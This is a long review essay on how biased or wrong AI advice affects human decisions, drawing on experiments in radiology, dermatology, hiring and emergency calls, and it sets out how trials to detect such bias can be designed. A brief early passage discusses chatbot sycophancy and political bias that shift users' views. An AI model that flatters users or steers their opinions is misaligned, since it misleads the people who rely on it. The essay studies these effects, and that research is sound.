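Fisher and colleagues used this kind of design in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with a chatbot that had been given a liberal lean, a conservative lean or neither. People moved towards the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party. This persuasion would not have shown up if each person had been matched with a like-minded chatbot.

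Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar effect in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. While people wrote about a social issue, an AI assistant suggested text that favoured one side. Their attitudes shifted towards that side, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. The researchers chose which side the assistant favoured, rather than matching it to each user's existing view.

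An AI can persuade people whatever their starting view, and its agreement can further strengthen a view they already hold. If people who disagree with the AI move 5 points toward its position and people who agree with it move 8, the extra 3 points may come from agreement. The effect of agreement could be larger than that, because people who already hold a strong view have less room to move on the scale. The study also needs a group without AI, since people's views can change just from thinking about a question again.

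The same check works on the chatbot. Von Felten (2025), in *Beyond Isolation*, asked ChatGPT whether the political right was destroying democracy, ending with "am I right?", and then asked the same about the left. ChatGPT offered reasons for the first claim but asked the user to explain the second. One answer to each question proves little about the model. A sycophantic chatbot would agree with both claims, while one with a political lean would agree with only one. In a mixed group of users, sycophancy can push opposing users apart, while a fixed lean shifts everyone in the same direction.

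### From personal quarrels to professional decisions

Cheng and colleagues' participants were judging their own behaviour, and most people would like to hear that they were right. The result therefore applies more closely to a manager who asks a chatbot whether a dismissal was fair, or a doctor discussing a complaint from a patient, than to a recruiter, who has less at stake when comparing two strangers. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks are closer to professional decisions, and participants earned money for choosing well in many of them, but the chats lasted at most four minutes and nobody was judging a patient or an applicant.

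Experts seem to prefer advice that agrees with them. Von Felten cites a study by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched expert judgement. The Dutch police officers similarly followed recommendations that fitted their intuition. Neither result shows that agreement strengthened a bias, because people who accept matching advice may have made the same decision without it.

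None of these experiments measured a gap in how groups were treated, so any effect on unequal treatment is an inference. A recruiter who repeatedly tells a chatbot about their doubts over applicants with foreign names could get a series of plausible reasons to reject them. The chatbot might equally point out a qualification the recruiter had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that this kind of correction is more likely than most researchers expected, but they do not rule out that a chatbot could reinforce firmly held prejudices.

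Recruiters can reduce the risk by not telling the chatbot which way they lean. "Compare these two files against the job requirements" gives it less to agree with than "I'm inclined to reject her because of the gap in her CV." They can still write down their own judgement first, outside the chat, a step that helped people use risk scores more evenly. They could still double-count the evidence, because the AI would be reading the same files they did.

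## Does skill protect people from biased or wrong advice?

Writing down a judgement before consulting an AI is most useful when the judgement is sound, so the user's skill matters. Skill here can mean at least three things: domain expertise (skill in the task itself, such as reading mammograms), AI literacy (knowledge of how AI systems work and fail), and experience with a tool (familiarity with a particular program and how it tends to behave).

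People can have domain expertise, AI literacy or experience with a particular tool without having the other two. A senior radiologist may never have used an AI, and a programmer who can explain why image classifiers fail may be unable to find a tumour. A nurse who has used one alert system for five years may know that it gives too many warnings about a certain drug without knowing why. Domain experts can compare the AI's answer with their own. AI literacy gives people reasons to doubt a fluent answer, and experience with a tool could teach them which of its answers to doubt. Studies often fail to separate the three, for instance by sorting participants by years in the profession, which may also reflect how much they have used AI.

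The best evidence is for domain expertise, which usually weakens the effect of wrong advice without removing it. Researchers have barely tested whether AI literacy or experience with a tool does the same.

### Wrong advice in breast imaging

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

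| Radiologists | Number | Right category when the advice was correct | Right category when the advice was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the advice was correct, the three groups of radiologists did almost equally well, so a hospital that tried out an accurate AI would see little reason to prefer senior readers. When the advice was wrong, moderate experience made hardly any difference. The very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), did much better than the others but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

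The table compares people's accuracy when the advice was correct with their accuracy when it was wrong. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with reading without AI. Part of each difference is the help that correct advice gave, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy people lost because of wrong advice. For example, if the inexperienced readers would have been right half the time alone, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 30.

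The readers' errors also tended to match the AI's suggestions. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced readers followed it more than experienced readers did. On the study's measure of this bias, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4, and very experienced readers 1.2. An AI that tends to rate mammograms too high would therefore cause more needless alarm in a department staffed by inexperienced readers.

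The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level, but not how often it does so in a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The frequent errors may have put some radiologists on their guard, so a rare error could be more persuasive.

A smaller experiment found almost complete protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues tested 20 radiology residents (doctors training as specialists). Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented case reports that included an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had two versions, and each resident saw only one of them.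 In one version the estimate fitted the findings, and in the other it differed from that estimate by at least 33 percentage points.

The early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy, 77% of the time when the estimate fitted and 45% of the time when it was misleading. The advanced residents did so 91% and 89% of the time, respectively. For the cancers, the early-stage residents chose correctly in 23 of 25 responses when the estimate fitted and in 12 of 25 when it made the cancer look less likely.

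Each group had only ten people. The advanced residents had both more years of training and the special rotation, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. It also lacked a group without AI estimates. Still, the trainees resisted wrong advice better than Dratsch and colleagues' veterans did, and the materials may explain why. The residents read written reports that already described the findings, so anyone who knew the standard could see that a low risk estimate did not fit the description. Dratsch and colleagues' readers had to interpret the image themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check, which fits this explanation.

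### Lay people, doctors and fluent explanations

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested how 623 lay people and 153 primary-care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with AI support. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

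The researchers gave GPT-4V the other model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it only to explain the reasons for that diagnosis. Even a wrong diagnosis therefore came with a fluent argument for it. For instance, when the other model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the explanation pointed to the mole's uneven shape, colour and border.

The table shows how many percentage points the lay people's accuracy changed.

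| What lay people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Answer and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Answer and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Answer and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People followed the AI more when it gave a written explanation, so written explanations produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The loss was statistically reliably larger than with the bare answer, though overall accuracy did not differ reliably among the four displays. Even poor explanations persuaded people, since written explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor still helped lay people more than poor heat maps did when the AI was right.

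The overall gain depends on how often the AI is right, which was 83% of cases in the experiment. If the effects in the last row stayed the same, written explanations would raise accuracy only with an AI that was right in more than about 61% of cases.

The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph, and their AI distinguished 34 conditions. Working alone, they listed the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. With the AI, this rose to about 33%. The AI was right in about 79% of the cases they saw. When it was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted its errors.

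But the physicians' accuracy of 11.5% could not fall much. If they did equally well on the photographs that the AI got wrong, copying every wrong answer would have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by at most 11.5 points, while it could have lowered the lay people's by about 70. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, even though the physician has deferred to the AI completely.

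The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the same task as the physicians. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they got none of the photographs right when the AI was wrong. This is better evidence that expertise helps, but the definition doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI altogether and was right 11.5% of the time would still have about a three-in-four chance of being counted as deferential, because each physician saw only two or three photographs with wrong advice.

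The same problem affects the finding that the weakest performers deferred most. Before they saw the AI's advice, deferential lay people had been right 66% of the time and the others 73%. People who are worse at the task are less likely to get the AI's two errors right, whether or not they listen to it, so some of the difference follows from how deference is defined. The finding may well be true, and it would be worrying, because these people also have the most to gain from good advice.

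Written explanations helped the physicians least, raising their accuracy by 18 points compared with 26 for the answer alone. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that doctors do best without explanations. In another experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists did slightly better with explanations, averaging 82.7% accuracy compared with 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone, although 20 of the 76 did worse.

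Xu and colleagues also trained their AI to perform similarly on light and dark skin. With its help, the gap in lay people's accuracy between skin tones shrank from 3.2 points to 1.7, and the physicians' gap shrank from 4.6 to 2.9. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested whether each gap differed from zero, not whether it had changed, and the physicians' gap was not reliably different from zero even before the AI helped them. The researchers also selected photographs that made the physicians' AI look better than it was. In general testing, it averaged 48% accuracy on the four diseases that made up most of the task.

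### Advice before or after the user's own judgement

Xu and colleagues showed half of their participants the AI's advice from the start, and the other half only after they had given a first answer. The first group then reconsidered each photograph with the advice hidden. By the end, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The order seemed to matter more for deference. Among lay people, the share who counted as deferential was about 8 points higher when the AI came first, though this could be chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw written explanations. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four people. Columbia DBMI presents doctors' resistance as vulnerable because it depends on their thinking first. That may be right, but this experiment alone is weak evidence for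 it.

Green and Chen's pretrial experiment strengthens the case for having people answer before they see the AI's advice, since participants who estimated first used the risk score more evenly. But answering first may protect only the current decision, because Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first and still learned the AI's bias.

### Why experts resist, and why accuracy is not resistance

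In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu attributes the difference to how people use the AI's explanations. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against their training, whereas a lay person may use those reasons to form an opinion.

This would help even if both trusted the AI equally. Suppose an AI that is right five times in six says a mole is a melanoma, which counts as odds of 5 to 1 in favour. A dermatologist's own examination gives odds of 9 to 1 against. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are 5 to 9, or a 36% chance of melanoma, and the dermatologist rejects the AI's answer. A novice who reasons just as correctly, but can see only enough to put the odds at 2 to 1 against, gets combined odds of 5 to 2 in favour, or a 71% chance, and accepts it.

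On this account, expertise protects people only in cases where it gives them strong enough evidence to outweigh the wrong advice. When a mole is so unusual that the dermatologist's own evidence is also only 2 to 1, the dermatologist will follow the wrong advice, as the novice does. This could be why very experienced radiologists still went wrong so often.

Experts can also look more resistant to wrong advice than they are because they are more accurate to begin with. One way to measure susceptibility is the share of right answers that people give up when the advice is wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

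| | Right alone | Right with wrong advice | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90% | 60% | One in three |
| Doctor B | 50% | 40% | One in five |

Doctor A is better at the job, even when the AI is wrong, but is more easily misled. The experienced radiologists may also have been more accurate without being harder to mislead. With wrong advice, the very experienced readers were right 45.5% of the time and the inexperienced ones 19.8%. If they would have scored 75% and 33% alone, both groups lost about 40% of their correct answers, and experience made them no less susceptible. Nobody can tell whether this happened, because there are no scores for unaided reading.

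Agreement with a wrong AI also overstates its influence, because people make some of the same mistakes without help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant analysed every conversation, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not.

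More than two-thirds of the apparent copying might therefore have happened anyway, and the remaining 17 points could be chance in a study of this size. The cases were deliberately difficult, which probably raised the rate of shared mistakes. Even so, a researcher who counted only agreement with visible wrong advice would have attributed all the apparent copying to the assistant.

### Does training in AI help?

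AI literacy courses are an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the chatbot's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

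| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about twice as large, or 28 points in reasoning and 37 in the leading diagnosis. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the chatbot. Those who did not consult it could not have been misled, so the loss among those who did was probably even larger.

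A 20-hour course did not make the physicians in this trial immune to wrong advice, but it may still have helped. As Sánchez notes, everyone in the trial had taken it, and untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. Measuring the effect of training would require giving the same wrong advice to trained and untrained physicians. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so, as in the mammography experiment, the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of helpful advice.

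A follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested adding behavioral nudges to the training. All 72 physicians had taken AI training and could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light showing how far to trust its recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

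The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Trained physicians could therefore still improve with help at the moment of decision. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one worked. The case-by-case light seems more likely to have helped, because it showed physicians where to look. The general warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments gave no such guidance, and their benefits were inconsistent.

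But the light is also AI advice, and it works only when the other models detect the error. They may easily detect a clear clinical mistake that researchers have planted, but may miss a bias that all the models have learned, for example from textbooks that describe a disease mainly in men. If the three models shared the chatbot's bias, the light would be green, and physicians might then check the recommendation less than they would have without it.

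Training could also be more practical than lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that added a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot to a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. According to the paper, there has been little evaluation of automation bias at this stage of training. Students might learn more from following wrong advice and then discovering the error than from being told that errors happen, but that is a guess until somebody compares the two.

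### Does trust become more accurate with use?

People's trust in a tool is well calibrated if they rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Someone who uses a tool every day could learn when to trust it, or could just become more comfortable with it and so trust all of its answers more.

Very little research follows people for long enough to show whether they learn to be warier of wrong advice. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, describes an experiment that varied the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions. The order did not affect how readily they accepted later suggestions. If the physicians had quickly adjusted their trust, those who saw the errors first should have become warier. But the experiment was short, so they had little time to learn, and they may not have noticed the errors.

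Domain expertise produced the clearest case of well-calibrated trust. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked their residents to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced residents gave fitting estimates a median rating of 5 and misleading ones a 1, while early-stage residents gave them 4 and 3. The advanced residents had never used this AI before, since it existed only in the experiment. They could tell its good estimates from its bad ones because they could judge the cases themselves.

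Experience can improve trust only if users find out when the tool was wrong, and in many jobs they rarely do. Sánchez describes how hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. An evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays then found that the program had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had used it every day, but they saw one patient at a time, and when a patient deteriorates without an alert, it does not look like a software fault.

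A bias against a small group would be harder still to notice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor sees 200 patients, of whom 20 belong to a minority. The AI misjudges 5% of the majority patients and 20% of the minority patients, which is nine people and four people. Even a doctor who noticed every error would mostly remember errors about the majority. The doctor would have to count the errors in each group and divide by the number of patients in it to see that the AI is four times as likely to be wrong about the minority.

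Long use of AI may also weaken the expertise that protects people. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, whose clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. If the AI did cause it, using the tool made these doctors less able to notice what the AI had missed.

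### Wrong advice and biased advice

Almost all of this evidence is about wrong advice in general, not errors that mainly affected one group of patients. Someone who resists wrong advice well on average may still be worse at resisting it for some groups of patients.

For example, suppose an AI misses ten of every hundred cancers in both light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. A novice who accepts all its advice misses the same ten in each group. A specialist who trained mostly on light skin catches eight of those ten in light-skinned patients but only four in dark-skinned patients, and so misses two and six. The specialist misses fewer cancers in both groups, but introduces a gap of four percentage points between them. The generalists in Groh and colleagues' experiment may have had the same kind of uneven knowledge.

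Deference can also create a gap between groups if the AI is less accurate for one of them. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that written explanations would raise lay people's accuracy by about 8 percentage points for a group in which the AI was right 83% of the time, but lower it by about 2 points for a group in which the AI was right 55% of the time. This assumes that people would follow the AI equally readily for both groups.

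Domain expertise also helps less when a biased recommendation does not conflict with the facts of the case, as when a recruiter chooses between equally good applicants. This may be one reason hiring experience did not help predict who copied the AI in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, neither race nor religion biased their decisions. When a biased algorithm recommended what to do, both clinicians and non-experts chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

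The clinicians therefore had no bias to begin with, and they took on the algorithm's bias despite their clinical training. Many of them may have had no special skill in deciding when a crisis needs the police, so the result is weaker evidence about specialists working in their own field. But it is the most direct evidence on the question, and it does not support the idea that clinical training is enough to protect people from biased advice.

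Changing the wording of the AI's output helped more. When the same kind of biased system only flagged something about the case, without recommending a response, participants' decisions stayed unbiased. They still had to work out what the flag meant for the person involved. A hospital or an employer could copy this by having its AI describe what it found and leaving the recommendation to staff. However, a flag that is wrong more often for one group could still mislead people who take it as fact.

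## How must an experiment be built to reveal the bias?

The emergency-call experiment could show that clinicians took on an algorithm's bias because other participants decided without AI or with advice from an unbiased algorithm. The mammography experiment had no unaided readings, so it could not measure how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. Researchers have to plan such comparisons before recruiting participants.

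Suppose a health service wants to test whether an AI that advises family doctors on chest pain leads them to treat women and men unequally. The doctor reads a patient's notes and decides whether to refer the patient urgently to a heart specialist, and the AI recommends for or against referral. All figures for this trial are invented.

### Matched patients with known answers

The researchers write two versions of each of 40 cases, one about a woman and one about a man, with identical symptoms and test results. Each doctor sees one version of each case, chosen at random so that 20 are about women and 20 are about men. If doctors then refer men more often, the cause is the patient's sex. Hospital records could not show this, because the men in them may have been sicker than the women.

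The same symptom can mean a different risk for a woman and a man, so identical notes can call for different decisions. A panel of heart specialists judges both versions of each case, and the researchers keep only the cases where the right answer is the same. Pretesting can also expose unintended clues. When Wilson and colleagues asked people to rate the work histories they had invented for their study, the raters said they had used jobs' start and end dates as signs of quality, so the researchers removed the dates.

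The trial must also show the patient's group in a natural way. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes call summaries that explicitly stated the person's race and sometimes his religion. The paper acknowledges that a name, an accent or a picture might have triggered biases that these labels did not, so its participants may have been biased from the start. But people can overlook a subtle signal. A patient's sex appears in any medical record, so the referral trial can state it openly and add a name and a photograph.

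For these 40 cases, the researchers need the decisions of doctors without AI, the AI's recommendations, and the decisions of doctors with AI. If the unaided doctors had easier cases, the cases could explain a difference between the two groups of doctors. The AI's recommendations are easy to collect because the software can record them even when the doctor doesn't see them.

### Planting the bias

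A real AI may make most of its errors on difficult cases, where doctors also make mistakes without help. The researchers therefore write the recommendations themselves and introduce a bias of known size. They make three versions of the AI: one neutral, one biased against women and one biased against men.

The versions of the AI should differ only in their bias. In the emergency-call experiment, the biased algorithm also recommended the police more often overall than the unbiased one. The researchers suggest this may be why clinicians ignored the biased algorithm's flags but followed the unbiased one's. The table shows one way to avoid the problem. Ten of the 20 women and ten of the 20 men need a referral, and each version makes eight errors.

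| Version of the AI | Women it wrongly advises against referring | Women it wrongly advises referring | Men it wrongly advises against referring | Men it wrongly advises referring | Women it recommends for referral | Men it recommends for referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Biased against women | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Biased against men | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 6 |

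All three versions are right for 80% of the women and 80% of the men, and all recommend 20 referrals. But the version biased against women recommends referral for 70% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 40 percentage points. In that version, the four people wrongly recommended for referral are all men, and the four wrongly passed over are all women. If three of the four wrongly recommended were men and three of the four wrongly passed over were women, the gap would be 20 points.

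The experiment must include some wrong advice because a doctor who agrees with correct advice may have copied it or reached the same conclusion independently. The errors should not come too early, since a doctor who sees an obvious mistake early on may ignore the AI from then on. For this reason, Vicente and Matute left the samples that their AI got wrong out of the first ten trials.

Planting bias in both directions shows whether doctors follow one direction more readily than the other. The neutral AI shows what happens when doctors get unbiased advice. Suppose the trial produces these gaps in referral rates, where a positive number means men were referred more often.

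| What the doctors saw | Gap in the AI's advice | Gap in the doctors' referrals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 4 |
| Neutral AI | 0 | 2 |
| AI biased against women | 40 | 16 |
| AI biased against men | −40 | −8 |

These doctors followed the advice more readily when it disadvantaged women. Neutral advice alone reduced the gap by 2 points. Measured from the neutral AI, the bias against women moved the gap by 14 points and the bias against men moved it by 10. A trial without a neutral AI would have missed this difference, because each bias moved the gap by 12 points compared with the doctors who had no AI.

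### Recruiting and informing the doctors

Doctors who know that a trial is about sex bias may take unusual care to treat women and men alike. Researchers can truthfully tell them that the trial studies how AI affects referrals, and explain the rest afterwards. They can also include material that obscures the trial's purpose. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues included a candidate without the right qualifications partly for this reason, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

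Hiding an experiment's purpose may not be enough to reveal bias if participants feel watched. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played from the same script by either a white man or a Black woman. They did not know that the study compared patients by race and sex. An earlier study with the same videos had found a bias, and the researchers expected to see it again. Instead, the physicians gave more accurate answers about the Black woman, even before they consulted an AI. One explanation the researchers offer is that one of them was observing the physicians on a video call.

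To find out whether skill protects doctors from the AI's bias, the health service recruits equal numbers of trainees and experienced doctors. It randomises them separately within each level, so that the same mix uses each version of the AI. Each doctor first judges a few cases alone, because a job title is only a rough guide to skill. Researchers can't assign experience at random, so the two levels may still differ in other ways, such as age or familiarity with computers. Giving AI training to a random half of the doctors at each level would separate the effect of AI literacy from that of domain expertise.

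In the final phase, the doctors who had AI support judge new cases without it. If they still refer too few women, they have inherited the bias. They should be compared with doctors who have judged as many cases but never had the AI, because practice or fatigue can change anyone's decisions.

### Effects that change with use

The doctors may use the AI differently on their hundredth day than on their first. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people made reliably more errors on the second five samples that the AI got wrong than on the first five. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi proposed a framework for measuring such changes. It defines four effects, each comparing the results the same people would get on a given case after different histories with the AI.

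| Effect | One history | The history it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Global | AI on every case up to and including this one | Never any AI |
| Immediate | AI for the first time on this case | Never any AI |
| Habituation | AI on every case up to and including this one | AI for the first time on this case |
| Skilling | AI on every earlier case, but not on this one | Never any AI |

The global effect, *A* − *N*, is the sum of the immediate effect, *F* − *N*, and the habituation effect, *A* − *F*. Here *A* is the average result with AI on every case, *F* is the result with AI for the first time, and *N* is the result with no AI.

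Wang and Baiocchi define the effects for average outcomes. Extending their definitions to a group gap uses the same arithmetic, because a gap is one average minus another. The effect on the gap is the effect for men minus the effect for women. In the referral trial, suppose that on their hundredth case, doctors with the four histories refer these shares of the patients who need a referral.

| History with the AI | Men | Women | Average | Gap |
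|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 76% | 78% | 4 points |
| For the first time | 82% | 78% | 80% | 4 points |
| On every case | 82% | 70% | 76% | 12 points |
| On every case until now | 80% | 70% | 75% | 10 points |

Subtracting the rows gives the four effects, in percentage points.

| Effect | On men | On women | On the average | On the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
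| Habituation | 0 | −8 | −4 | +8 |
| Global | +2 | −6 | −2 | +8 |
| Skilling | 0 | −6 | −3 | +6 |

When doctors first use the AI, it helps women and men equally. As they keep using it, they miss more of the women who need a specialist, and they continue to do so after the AI is removed. Researchers who gave each doctor only one session could conclude that the AI was useful and fair. Measuring only the global effect would reveal the harm, but not that it came from repeated use.

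This difference affects what the health service should do. If an AI does harm at first but helps later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practise on realistic cases before they use it for real decisions. If a benefit fades, people may have begun to accept all of the AI's advice or to ignore all of it. Researchers can't tell which from the effects alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Regular retraining might help, as might showing the advice only on the cases where it is most useful.

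Comparing doctors at the same point in the trial also avoids counting other changes over time as habituation. For example, if winter brings more difficult patients, both first-time and long-term users see them.

### Randomising by case or by doctor

The simplest trial randomizes, for each patient, whether the doctor sees the AI's advice. This is convenient, and each doctor serves as their own comparison. But if doctors learn from the AI, they also apply what they have learned to the cases where the advice is hidden.

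Suppose the doctors in the table learned just as much from seeing the AI on half their cases as from seeing it on all of them. Their gap would be 12 points with the advice and 10 without it. The trial's estimate would be that the AI adds 2 points, but the health service would see the gap rise by 8, from 4 points to 12. The unaided decisions are a poor baseline because the AI has already influenced them.

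Vicente and Matute's third experiment shows how much earlier use of the AI can shrink the measured effect. Half of the participants started with the AI and half without it, and then they switched. In the first phase, the error rate on the critical samples was 30 points higher with the AI than without it. In the second phase it was only 4 points higher, because the people now working alone had already used the AI. Averaging the two phases would give 17 points, little more than half the effect among people with no earlier exposure.

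Hiding the AI on some cases also gives people less exposure to it than they would get in normal use. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who follows a risk score more readily the more often it appears. For example, when a score conflicts with the judge's own view, the judge might follow it 20% of the time if scores are very rare, 40% if half of the cases have one, and 60% if all of them do. Suppose that following every score would raise the detention rate by 30 percentage points. Full use would then raise it by 18 points (0.6 × 30), but a trial that shows the score in half of the cases would measure a rise of only 12 points (0.4 × 30).

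In a second model by Raji and Liu, judges have a limited capacity to respond to high-risk warnings and follow fewer as the warnings become more frequent, so a trial that shows the score in only half of the cases overstates its effect. In a third, judges lose trust when they see errors in the score, which also distorts the estimate. A trial's results therefore depend on how often its AI raises an alert and how often it errs, and both rates should be close to what users would see in practice. The referral AI's error rate of 20% is a compromise, since a lower rate would leave too few errors to study.

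Raji and Liu also ran simulations using data from a real court trial that had only one judge, dividing its cases among several simulated judges with these habits. Changing how often each judge saw the score changed the score's estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. This suggests that a poor design can distort comparisons between groups as well as averages. Because the simulations relied on assumptions about how judges behave, they show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

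A standard check for spillover can miss the problem. It reshuffles the record of which cases had a score, to see whether a score in one case affected the next decision. But reshuffling doesn't change the share of cases with a score, and in these models that share shapes the judge's habits.

### Staggered starts and stops

Randomising by doctor gives each doctor a fixed schedule. If half always have the AI and half never do, the trial measures the global effect well but not the other three. Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design, in which some doctors start using the AI partway through and others stop. The ordinary stepped wedge, familiar in medicine, has only staggered starts. The table shows the double version for a trial with three blocks of cases.

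| Schedule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | History shown in block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | On every case |
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI | Never |
| Late start | No AI | No AI | AI | For the first time |
| Late stop | AI | AI | No AI | On every case until now |
| Early start | No AI | AI | AI | None of the four |
| Early stop | AI | No AI | No AI | None of the four |

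In block 3, the first four schedules supply the four averages needed to calculate every effect. The early starters and early stoppers serve the same purpose in block 2, where the late starters still count as doctors who have never had the AI. The blocks should be short, because a doctor who has had the AI for 20 cases is no longer a first-time user.

The drawback of the double wedge is that each comparison uses only some of the doctors, and fewer of them as the trial gets longer. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people who agree with an AI more often as they use it, and compared how well the double wedge and randomising by case estimate the global effect. If full exposure raised agreement by 20 percentage points, the double wedge gave the smaller overall error only in trials with more than about 175 decision-makers. That threshold rose to about 833 for a 10-point increase and about 3,678 for a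 5-point increase. In smaller trials, randomising by case was biased but still closer to the truth on average, because its estimates were less noisy. But it offers no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects.

Few trials are large enough. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026, and the median number of decision-makers was 89. Only 51 trials examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the AI was removed. Some of the others presumably had too few decisions per person for habits to form, though the median was 28. Researchers randomised by decision in 52 trials, and in another 65 they had each person work both with and without the algorithm in turn, which carries the risk seen in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. The counts may be slightly off because the review was rapid, with an AI tool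 selecting the papers and one person checking and correcting the data.

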